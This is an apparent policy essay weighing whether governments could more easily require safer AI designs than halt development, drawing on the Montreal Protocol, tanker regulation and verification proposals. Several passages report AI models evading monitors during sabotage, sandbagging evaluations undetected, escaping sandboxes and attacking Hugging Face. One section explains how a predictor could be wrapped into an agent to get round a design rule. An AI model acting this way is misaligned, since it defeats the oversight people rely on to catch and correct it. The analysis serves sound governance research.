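Giving up a more efficient architecture could cost much more. In a looped Transformer, a block of layers feeds its output back into itself several times before the model writes anything, so some of the reasoning never appears as text. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that studies have found such models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing. An ordinary model would then need two to ten times as much computing as a looped one, a tax of 100% to 900%, which would make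 readable reasoning a costly design. Hiding part of the reasoning has another commercial advantage, since competitors find it harder to train their own models on it.

### Is the norm holding?

OpenAI used looping for part of Astra, which it released on September 3, 2026. The Information, a technology publication, had reported the looping a few days earlier. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the AI industry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of Korbak's, replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He and several colleagues said the company had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. If so, OpenAI voluntarily gave up some of the possible savings, but it hasn't disclosed how much.

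The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that Astra's system card describes "a substantial decrease" in readability compared with earlier models. OpenAI found that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and in its other tests Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

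It isn't clear that looping caused the decline. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studies one possible cause, rewarding a model for the wrong things during training. It also lists causes proposed by other researchers, including chains of thought accidentally leaking into the grading of answers. In 2025, OpenAI described a policy of treating the chain of thought during training as a private space where a model isn't punished for what it thinks. If a leak can undo such a policy, a company could intend to keep reasoning readable and still fail.

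Developers have followed the norm best on measurement. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), from Google DeepMind, offers a test that takes few resources to run and uses an AI model to rate whether reasoning is legible and covers the steps a reader would need. OpenAI added readability results to the system cards of older models and released many of its tests so that other developers could report their own results. The public knows about Astra's decline largely because OpenAI measured it and published the result.

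The norm looks much weaker as a limit on what companies build. OpenAI knew that readability had fallen substantially and released Astra anyway. That was arguably consistent with the 2025 recommendations, which allow developers to weigh readability against other evidence of safety, and OpenAI could point to Astra's better behaviour in tests. But a norm that allows this can't guarantee that reasoning will stay readable. Public criticism led to a reply from the chief scientist and a promise to share more details later, but OpenAI still released Astra the same week.

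Companies have their own reasons to want readable reasoning. When OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn. OpenAI has also said that monitoring has helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. These benefits offset some of the cost, so a company might keep reasoning partly readable even if its rivals didn't. But they would be unlikely to persuade a company to do so if unreadable reasoning needed only a tenth of the computing.

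Astra is therefore mixed evidence for the premise that competitors adopt costly designs only when forced to. OpenAI pays for extensive monitoring and says it held back on looping, though no law specifically required either. But it made these choices shortly after a serious incident and under close public scrutiny, and it accepted a large loss of readability in a more capable model. Nobody has yet shown that a leading company will keep paying a tax of 100% or more while its competitors avoid it.

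Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until none of a model's reasoning was readable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Kokotajlo said this would need "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will. No specification yet defines how much looping is too much, so each company decides for itself, and its competitors have no agreed limit to hold it to.

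## Is requiring a safer design politically easier than stopping development?

Kokotajlo's industry-wide standard would work only if companies or governments agreed on it. The objection's third premise is that governments that could impose such a rule could also stop AI development. Whether this is true depends partly on inspection, because few governments will sign a rule that rivals can break in secret. It also depends on politics, because the premise fails if some governments would accept a design requirement but refuse to halt development.

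### The case for asking for less

A halt would let companies keep selling their existing AI but not improve it, and investors who paid for growth wouldn't get it. Under a design requirement, companies could keep releasing better products, though at a higher cost. Their countries' AI industries would keep advancing, which matters to any government afraid of falling behind. President Donald Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

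Companies are also used to rules about how they develop products. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the chemical company DuPont worked with Congress on the Toxic Substances Control Act, which made companies test new chemicals at their own expense before selling them. In the same years, DuPont lobbied against restrictions on a product it already sold, the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans. DuPont evidently found a general condition on new products less threatening than a ban on an existing one.

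In 2023 some AI researchers, including people at Anthropic, argued for a conditional pause. A developer would promise in advance to stop building more capable models once its models showed certain dangerous abilities, and to resume only after meeting set safety targets. Companies would make this promise voluntarily at first, and governments would later turn it into law. If the targets were strict enough, the policy would be close to a design requirement, because a developer might be able to meet them only by building AI in a different way.

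Supporters of conditional pauses thought these would be easier to get than a plain pause for several reasons. A conditional pause specifies what is forbidden and until when, which a government that wants to "pause AI" would still have to decide. Companies give up money they might earn from later models, which is easier than giving up current earnings. People who doubt that AI will ever become dangerous have little reason to object, because they don't expect anyone to reach the threshold.

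Supporters also hoped that one success would lead to others. American presidents who get a law through Congress tend to find the next one easier, and a government can more easily impose a rule on a few reckless companies when most of the industry has already promised to follow it. Even someone who wanted to stop development permanently could pursue that goal by arguing for conditions that no developer could meet.

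Critics replied that the promises were vague about the most important part, which was how to show that a system capable of taking over was safe. Nobody knew which tests would do that, so the early policies left it for later. A company that judges its own readiness is also under competitive pressure to be lenient. One critic wanted outside organisations to decide instead, with no presumption that the pause would ever end. Others thought that "stop building bigger AIs" was perfectly clear and that the terms for restarting could wait. They also complained that respected researchers reduce the chances of a halt by calling it unrealistic.

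Events in 2023 weakly suggest that requiring a safer design is politically easier than stopping development. An open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training larger AI systems, but companies went on training them. By that autumn, Anthropic had published a policy that committed it to pause under certain conditions. The policy made an exception for cases where a less careful competitor might get ahead, and Anthropic removed the pledge to pause in February 2026, so companies may drop such commitments as easily as they make them.

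### Is a halt the simpler agreement?

Supporters of an international halt doubt that asking for less makes agreement much easier. They usually compare a halt with a controlled takeoff, in which governments jointly let frontier AI advance slowly under supervision and use closely controlled AI systems for alignment research. In their account, both plans begin with governments moving the world's advanced AI chips to sites where they can inspect one another, which would require large sacrifices from powerful states and companies. They argue that governments willing to make those sacrifices would already be taking the danger very seriously, and so would also be much more willing to stop development.

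Suppose that, on the scale of coordination used earlier, moving the chips takes 6 units, a controlled takeoff takes 6.5 and a halt takes 7. Any group of governments that can move the chips then has most of the coordination it needs for either agreement, and very few groups will be able to agree on a controlled takeoff but not a halt.

A halt might even take less coordination than a controlled takeoff, because people can agree to "everyone stop" without negotiating every detail. A controlled takeoff needs officials who can tell a safer training run from a more dangerous one, and keep doing so for years while companies lobby them. Those officials might end up serving the companies they regulate, or handing out permits as favours. Supporters of a halt therefore think it should be compared with a controlled takeoff that works. An agreement that only looks like one might be easier to reach than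 a halt, but it would give much less protection.

They concede that a halt has some of the same problems. If governments also ban research into better algorithms, somebody must decide which research the ban covers. They also concede that even a badly run controlled takeoff would probably slow AI down, and many of them would prefer one to no agreement.

A design requirement avoids part of the objection about officials. Under a controlled takeoff, officials have to judge each training run on its merits. A rule that forbids agents above a certain level applies to a type of system, so it leaves officials less room for favours. This advantage disappears if "agent" has no clear definition, because companies would argue that their newest products were not agents and officials would again have to judge case by case.

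Some people agree that a halt is simpler but expect a controlled takeoff to be more achievable because of what political leaders want. Experts disagree about alignment: some call it almost impossible, and others think it is manageable if developers are careful. Most leaders are over 50, and some may hope that advanced AI will extend their lives. Those leaders might privately accept a 20% risk of catastrophe that most voters would refuse. Governments might then ban private AI research and continue their own, openly or in secret.

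Supporters of a halt answer that secret projects would also undermine a controlled takeoff. They also doubt that many leaders are motivated by radical life extension, since plenty of people dismiss it as science fiction. Both sides are guessing about leaders' private motives, which is not a firm basis for choosing a treaty.

A more serious problem for the halt's supporters is that governments might only have to monitor how companies use the chips, without moving them. Agreeing to this would take less sacrifice, so it would be weaker evidence that a government was ready to stop development. The argument that a halt adds little difficulty after the first step works only if the first step is as hard as the supporters say.

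Grace doubts that coordination is so hard. She asks whether Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, really couldn't arrange a mutual pause if they wanted one, including policing it and talking to China's leader. If she is right, a halt and a design requirement are both feasible, and the third premise is true for practical purposes.

*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman's critique of a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, suggests that Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI under foreign inspection. An American president couldn't simply order a halt, because private companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending, courts hear challenges, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. These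 obstacles also apply to a design requirement, but a rule that demanded less of companies would presumably meet less resistance.

Friedman thinks the hardest question is who would keep the lead. China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment, while the United States would resist one that let China catch up. A halt tends to preserve whatever lead exists when it starts. A design requirement could reduce that lead, because companies would have to start again with a new kind of system and their experience with the old kind would count for less. Such a requirement could therefore be easier than a halt for China to accept, and harder for the United States.

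He recommends starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. Governments could follow this advice by requiring a safer design for a few dangerous uses and extending the rule later. It is difficult to limit a halt in development to a few uses, although the halt can be short.

### What an available design changes

If the only known way to build advanced AI is dangerous, governments have to choose between accepting the danger and giving up the benefits. A safer design lets them forbid the dangerous kind of AI and permit the safer kind. How much this helps depends on how many of the benefits the safer design can still provide.

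Suppose a government values unrestricted AI progress at 100 and puts its expected loss from the danger at R, in the same units. A permanent halt gives up all 100 and, for simplicity, removes all the danger, so the government accepts a halt if R is more than 100. Now suppose a design with a safety tax of t removes a share s of the danger. If benefits fall in proportion to efficiency, as in Christiano's simplest model, the government gives up 100 × t/(1 + t). It accepts the design requirement if

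R > 100 × t/((1 + t)s)

If the tax is 100% and the design removes 90% of the danger, the threshold is about 56, so any government that puts its expected loss between 56 and 100 would accept the requirement but refuse a halt. If the tax is 900%, the threshold is 100, and any government that would refuse a halt would also refuse the requirement. In general, the requirement is easier to accept than a halt only if the tax, t, is less than s/(1 − s), where s is the share of the danger that the design removes. For a design that removes half the danger, the tax would have to be below 100%.

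This suggests that a costly design helps governments agree only if it is extremely safe or its costs aren't extreme. But governments probably don't value all the benefits equally. A non-agentic system that advanced medicine might provide most of what voters want from AI, even if it was useless for running a business. A government that mainly wanted military agents would get almost nothing from it.

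The model's estimate of the loss from a temporary halt is also too high, because a halt postpones benefits without destroying them. If a government lost only 10 of the 100 units to a two-year delay, it might accept the delay much more readily than a permanent rule that doubled the cost of AI. The protection a temporary halt provided would depend on what happened when it ended.

Having a safer design available can also change which companies want a rule. A company that expects to make the safe product better than its competitors can could profit from a ban on the unsafe one. Something like this happened with CFCs.

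### The Montreal Protocol

CFCs are stable, cheap chemicals that companies used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams, solvents and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that they destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production and consumption by half by 1998, and in 1990 and 1992 they strengthened this to a complete ban. The Protocol resembles a design requirement more than a halt, which would have meant giving up refrigeration, because people could keep their refrigerators as long as manufacturers found a substitute for CFCs.

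The substitutes were expected to be expensive by any standard used so far. In 1979 DuPont reported that they would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten years of research. By the mid-1980s, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, companies expected to sell them for five to ten times the price of CFCs, a tax of 400% to 900%. The higher price mattered less to refrigerator buyers, since CFCs made up a small part of the total cost. If CFCs accounted for 1% of a refrigerator's price, for example, a substitute ten times as expensive would raise that price by 9%.

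People have argued ever since about whether substitutes made the agreement possible or the agreement produced the substitutes. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, points out that DuPont had identified the leading substitute, HFC-134a, by 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. By the time of the agreement, DuPont saw a large market for HFC-134a, so Pielke isn't surprised that the company came to support regulation.

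Ted Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, told Grist (2011) that the crucial advances came after governments had decided on the 50% cut. The main breakthroughs began in early 1988. DuPont and the other producers had dropped their research soon after 1980, when the threat of regulation faded. In 1986 DuPont gave officials the same assessment it had given in 1979, having done no further work. American producers were willing to accept something like a freeze on emissions but protested loudly against cuts of 50%.

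In 1979 most people took DuPont's assessment to mean that substitutes were probably hopeless. The assessment was the same in 1986, but environmental groups and officials presented it as a sign that several more years of work and a higher price would probably be enough to develop them. Parson thinks this new interpretation helped the negotiations a little. Maxwell and Briscoe give the prospect of substitutes more weight and say that the case for a phase-out became much stronger once industry conceded that it could develop them within five years.

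Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested the dispute by counting how often American patents and scientific articles mentioned 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. She compared these with industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Mentions of the substitutes were few and roughly level before 1987. They then rose, relative to the other chemicals, by about 400% in patents and 500% in articles. A second method, which builds the comparison group from the chemicals that best matched the substitutes, gave smaller increases of about 135% and 180%.

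Her results also count against the theory that DuPont had a secret breakthrough. A company with hidden inventions would have hurried to patent them once the agreement made them valuable, so patents should have jumped immediately, but they rose gradually. This is good evidence that regulation drove most of the research, but it doesn't establish how much the prospect of substitutes influenced the negotiators beforehand.

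Much of the disagreement is over what counts as "available". Chemists knew which molecules might work as substitutes long before 1987, but nobody had learned to make them cheaply on a large scale, tested their toxicity thoroughly or adapted existing equipment to use them. Proposals such as Scientist AI are at a similar stage, or an earlier one. If the comparison holds, a safe design can help governments agree before it is finished or cheap, as long as it is plausible enough that they expect companies to manage. The rule can then lead companies to fund much of the remaining work. DuPont says it spent $500 million on substitutes in the years after the agreement, according to MIT Technology Review.

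The negotiations are also direct evidence of how much governments would accept. The American delegation argued for eliminating CFCs, but the 1987 agreement required only a 50% cut. Three years later, governments agreed to a ban. Dugoua explains the change as a cycle in which a modest but binding agreement made companies innovate, which made further cuts cheaper and so made a stricter agreement possible. Recycling and more careful use made the early cuts fairly easy, while replacing the chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners took longer.

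If AI worked the same way, the third premise would be wrong about the order of events. Governments might be able to require a safer design only for some uses at first, and could require more as the safety tax fell. Their ability to agree would partly depend on the design, so we couldn't use it to conclude in advance that the design was unnecessary.

Producers of CFCs had an unusual reason to accept restrictions on them. In the United States, the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs had barely changed for more than a decade, and profits were thin. Producers expected better margins and fewer competitors in the market for substitutes, but customers would buy substitutes only if governments restricted CFCs. Falkner (2005) notes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont and the British company ICI also helped shape the positions governments took. An AI company would have a similar reason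 to accept a safe-design requirement only if it expected to earn more from a safe design than from its present products. A company that leads in building agents is unlikely to expect that.

CFCs and AI also differ in other ways. A refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, whereas a system that only answers questions can't do everything an agent can. Governments didn't expect CFCs to determine who wins wars. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made refusing to join costly. Governments took five years to go from the first agreement to the later amendments, which is a long time in AI development.

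One similarity between CFCs and frontier AI is the small number of producers. A reader of Pielke's essay recalls that Pieter Winsemius, a former Dutch environment minister, said in 1988 that only 38 companies made CFCs and that they would all fit in one room. Getting the frontier AI companies to negotiate should therefore be the easy part.

### Could a promised design weaken support for a halt?

The promise of a safe design that doesn't exist yet gives governments a reason to delay stopping development. Some supporters of a halt worry about this even when the people making the promise are sincere, because a politician who was inclined to stop AI may settle for "proceed with caution" after a trusted expert recommends it. They therefore ask researchers who work on other plans to say plainly that they would prefer a halt if they thought one was achievable.

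Restrictions on CFCs are an example of a partial solution reducing pressure for a larger one. Spray cans were the easiest use to give up, because manufacturers could switch to pumps. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. Maxwell and Briscoe report that public interest then waned. When American officials proposed wider restrictions in 1980, industry blocked them, and by the mid-1980s growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than offset the earlier fall in CFC use. More reassuring scientific estimates and a new administration hostile to regulation also contributed to the delay, so the spray-can ban was probably only part of the cause.

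Companies can also use a promised substitute to argue for more time. DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years to move away from CFCs, while the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted ten. An AI company could similarly support a design requirement in principle but ask to keep building ordinary agents until the safe design was ready. A fixed deadline would limit this tactic, because the company would have to stop building ordinary agents by then even if the safe design wasn't ready.

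A promising safety design can weaken support for a halt to development and still do more good than harm. Suppose, for illustration, that without the design governments would have a 10% chance of agreeing to a halt, and that a halt would raise the chance of a good outcome by 30 percentage points. The expected gain is 3 points. If the design lowers the chance of a halt to 5% but creates a 15% chance of a design requirement worth 20 points, the expected gain rises to 4.5 points. If the requirement is worth only 10 points, the expected gain is 3 points again, and if it is worth less, the weaker support for a halt does more harm than the design does good. Researchers can reduce this danger by being frank about how far a design is from working.

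Frightening evidence can override such calculations. In March 1988 DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs, and three weeks later the company announced that it would stop as substitutes became available, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. In between, a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere. The substitutes can't have improved much in three weeks. Supporters of an AI halt expect alarming demonstrations to have a similar effect. If they are right, a proposal that looks politically impossible now may look feasible after an incident.

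### What voters want

Polls from the autumn of 2026 show wide support for restraining AI, but few distinguish a halt from milder rules. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. The Los Angeles Times adds that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast could favour a halt, a design requirement or much milder regulation.

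The poll suggests that an argument for keeping AI under human control would have broader appeal across parties than an argument for slowing it down. Most people in both parties thought human control was important, while about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. A government could defend a design requirement as a way of keeping control, but a halt would be harder to defend without also persuading people that AI should slow down.

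CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which supports the view that a halt is harder to ask for. But wanting AI to slow down isn't the same as wanting a particular design, and a rule that doubled the price of popular products might lose support once people noticed the increase.

Public attitudes to AI could harden. In an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and a third saw a high risk of human extinction. About two-thirds opposed building new data centres in the United States. Refusing to build them would work a little like a cap, since it would limit computing power, although people have reasons for opposing them that are unrelated to dangerous AI. Half of those polled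 said AI was good for them personally, so they have something to lose from a halt.

Public opinion may matter less than these figures suggest. Pielke reports that ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems in a poll from the winter of 1987–88, after the United States had signed the Montreal Protocol. He also cites a review in which Congress acted in line with public support only about half the time, and opposition had a stronger effect than support. A design requirement that voters merely tolerated might therefore pass, while a halt they opposed probably wouldn't.

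### What the companies' own halts show

OpenAI has twice paused some of its own training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

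During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its monitoring and resumed training on October 1. Later that month, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research described other weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

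OpenAI's eleven-day pause is evidence that a leading company can stop training at short notice and start again. The commercial risk was limited, however. The median leading model stays on top for seven weeks, so OpenAI could hope to resume before a rival had gained much. A company that stopped alone for a year would face a much greater risk.

A binding halt would be harder to achieve than these pauses in some ways, because it would last longer and would have to include companies that had suffered no incident of their own and governments that wanted their AI industries to grow. But it would be easier in another way, because it would remove the main disadvantage of stopping alone, which is that competitors continue. A company that would stop for only 11 days by itself might accept a much longer stop if its rivals had to stop too. The Los Angeles Times reports that leaders of frontier AI companies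 have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

The American government has been less willing. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". After meeting technology leaders at the White House in September, he said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH. Such an agreement requires much less than a halt or a design requirement would, and the signing is consistent with the idea that smaller requests are easier to win.

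OpenAI's September halt was close to the conditional pause that researchers had proposed in 2023. The company stopped when something went wrong and resumed when it considered the problem fixed. But OpenAI set the condition itself and decided whether it had been met. The condition also concerned security, so the company could meet it by repairing software and restricting internet access, without changing the kind of AI it was building.

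## Is a design requirement harder to check than a halt?

OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume training in October 2026, but rival governments would want inspectors to confirm that everyone was following a rule. If checking a design requirement takes everything that checking a halt takes and more, then governments that can check the requirement can also check a halt. That would support the premise that a regime able to require a design could also stop development.

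### What inspectors have to find out

To check a halt, inspectors need to know where the AI chips are and whether anyone is using them for a large training run. For a cap, they must also count the computation in each run and notice if a company splits a large run into smaller ones. For a design requirement, inspectors also have to ask how the developer trained the model, whether the model in use is the one they examined, and what people do with it.

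| What inspectors must find out | Halt | Cap | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether a large training run is under way | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How much computation a run uses | Only if small runs stay legal | Yes | Yes, to tell which models the rule covers |
| How the developer trained the model | No | No | Yes |
| Whether the model in use is the one inspected | No | No | Yes |
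| How people use the model | Only if existing models are dangerous | Only if permitted models are dangerous | Yes, for a non-agentic design |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides the work in a similar way. It has separate chapters on locating chips, confirming that known chips aren't doing a large training run, and confirming that model evaluation results are authentic. An appendix covers a rule that all frontier development must follow a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

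A halt also allows cruder checks. With current methods, chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run a finished one. Chips linked by slow cables can run existing models but can't train large new ones, and an inspector can check the cables. Under a design requirement, companies need fast cables for permitted training, and they could use the same cables for a forbidden run. If inspectors enforcing a halt can't tell what some chips are doing, they can have the chips switched off. Inspectors enforcing a design requirement could do that too, but they would be stopping permitted work.

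### A draft treaty for a halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for MIRI under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. It measures training in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Governments would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Existing models could receive up to 10²³ FLOP of further training.

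This is formally a cap, but it is low enough to work as a halt. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues' 2026 conference version keeps the limits of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

Within 120 days, governments would have to put every chip cluster more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors would watch the declared facilities in person and with cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the operators' declared work. They would also track new chips from the factory. This is feasible because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips and ASML makes all the machines for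 a critical manufacturing step.

Even the clusters that are hardest to find could break the ban. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the speed they assume, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach the forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, and 100 would reach it in about four months. The limit leaves some margin, however, because it is below the level at which the drafters expect AI to be dangerous with current algorithms.

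That margin would shrink as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years, and a week of training on 16 undeclared H100s would then match a run that the treaty forbids today. The draft therefore also bans research into better ways of training general AI, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in some organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. This may be feasible because the leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, but the drafters concede that a few people trying a new approach on ordinary computers might escape notice.

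A design requirement would make this problem worse. Companies would keep improving the algorithms for the permitted design, and many of those improvements would probably work for forbidden designs too. A hidden cluster of a given size would become more dangerous each year, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller ones.

The draft has other weaknesses. The United States and China must both agree to any inspection of a suspected site, so either could block an inspection on its own territory and leave the other to rely on its spies. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that a country with chips could break out of the agreement quickly, and that a new kind of AI that needed few chips would undermine it.

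They rely heavily on a halt being easier to check than a rule about use, writing that it is "much easier" to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they thought existing systems weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face less than a year later, so a halt agreed now might need some checks on use as well, and its advantage shrinks as existing models become more dangerous.

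### Checking how a developer trained a model

The draft treaty already contains a small design requirement. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to show officials their code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and hand over copies of the unfinished model on request. Applying the same checks to larger runs would take more inspectors but no new kind of authority.

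An inspector can check a training record without repeating the whole run. The developer saves the model at regular intervals, and the inspector picks some intervals at random, reruns them with the declared code and data, and compares the results with the saved copies. If the developer cheated in 5% of the intervals, rerunning 20 random intervals would catch it about 64% of the time, and rerunning 60 would catch it about 95% of the time. But these checks can't reveal training that took place somewhere else, or after the last saved copy.

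*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes partial reruns among its mechanisms, along with taps on network cables, checks of data and code, and certificates in which the hardware records what it has run. Some of the tools for watching buildings and equipment are already in wide use. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Reliable checks built into chips are further away. A 2024 estimate they cite gave two to five years for versions that could withstand a government secretly trying to cheat, and by late 2025 they knew of no significant progress.

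Outside evaluators currently learn very little about how companies train models. A post by a METR staff member on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes how METR questioned OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta about the risk of losing control of their AI. METR had to connect every question to that risk in advance, so it couldn't simply ask the companies to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. A friend of the author compared the process to auditing a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether any doors might be unlocked.

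All four companies said they didn't use architectures that let models reason in something other than English. An inspector enforcing a design requirement would need more than a statement, because a developer can change the architecture from one model to the next. OpenAI did this when it used looping in part of Astra.

The post argues that checking would become "almost trivial" if outsiders could see all AI research, as they could under the AI Futures Project's proposal for joint American and Chinese regulation. Anyone could read the training code to see whether a company was following the rule. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from secrecy, which governments could end, though companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The proposal would still keep customers' data private, so outsiders could see how a company had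 trained a model but not everything people did with it.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

For a non-agentic design, inspecting the training isn't enough, because somebody can build an agent around the finished model. Suppose inspectors watch a company train a predictor like Scientist AI, test it, and record a digital fingerprint of its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model passes. The company then writes a program that does the following:

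1. It lists 20 actions that might help to reach some goal, perhaps with the help of a small language model.
2. It asks the predictor how likely each action is to lead to the goal.
3. It carries out the most promising one, for example by sending an email or running a command on another computer.
4. It adds the result to its notes and goes back to the first step.

The predictor still only estimates probabilities, and its fingerprint hasn't changed, but the predictor and the program together make an agent. After 500 rounds, the program has sent the predictor 10,000 queries, which might look like the work of a busy research team. The program can run on an ordinary computer far from any declared facility.

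Scientist AI's lack of memory wouldn't prevent this, because the program keeps notes. The safety check might stop customers who only buy access to the system, but anyone who has the parameters can run the model without the check. A treaty has to guard against those people, since they include the developer and perhaps its government.

A predictor might also make a poor agent. Each answer takes Scientist AI many steps of computation, so an agent that needed 20 answers for every action could be slow and expensive. If it were much worse than an ordinary agent, a government would have less reason to cheat in this way.

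More training could make it a better agent, and a little might be enough. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, or fragment of a word. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on a billion more tokens would then take 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is well below the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring, and 16 H100s could do it in about 11 hours. (The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how much training it would take to turn a Scientist AI into a capable agent.)

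To prevent this, inspectors would have to keep every copy of the model in a watched facility. That is harder than tracking chips, because ten thousand chips need a large building and a lot of electricity, while 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fit on a portable drive. Inspectors would also have to monitor the questions people ask the model. Rerunning a sample of them would prove that the model gave certain answers, but it wouldn't show what anyone did with those answers. Inspectors would learn more by reading the questions, but companies and armies would object to foreign officials doing that.

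Companies already monitor how customers use their models, for example to catch people trying to make biological weapons. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how comprehensive this monitoring is, or whether it would stay reliable as AI became more capable. The monitoring also depends on the company wanting to catch the offender, and it may not want to if the company itself or its government is breaking the rule.

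Formally proven designs might be easier to inspect. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a short program can check a proof. Inspectors therefore wouldn't need to know how the system was trained. If the proof covered every action the system could take, connecting it to new tools wouldn't make it unsafe. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the chips ran only the proven system.

### Why tanker equipment was easier to check than discharges

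For oil tankers, requiring a design worked better than limiting behaviour. After delivering their cargo, tankers used to fill some tanks with seawater for ballast and wash out others, then dump the oily water before reaching port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that about 400 tons of oil clung to an average tanker's tanks after each delivery, and that tankers dumped a million tons or more a year.

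Governments adopted two kinds of rule under the MARPOL treaty. The first limited how much oil ships could discharge. Near coasts, captains could release only water that left no visible oil, and elsewhere no more than 60 litres of oil per mile. Over a whole voyage, they could release no more than 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity, which is less than seven tons for a tanker that carries 100,000 tons. The second kind required ships to have separate tanks for ballast water, a system for washing tanks with crude oil instead of seawater, or both, depending on the ship's age and size.

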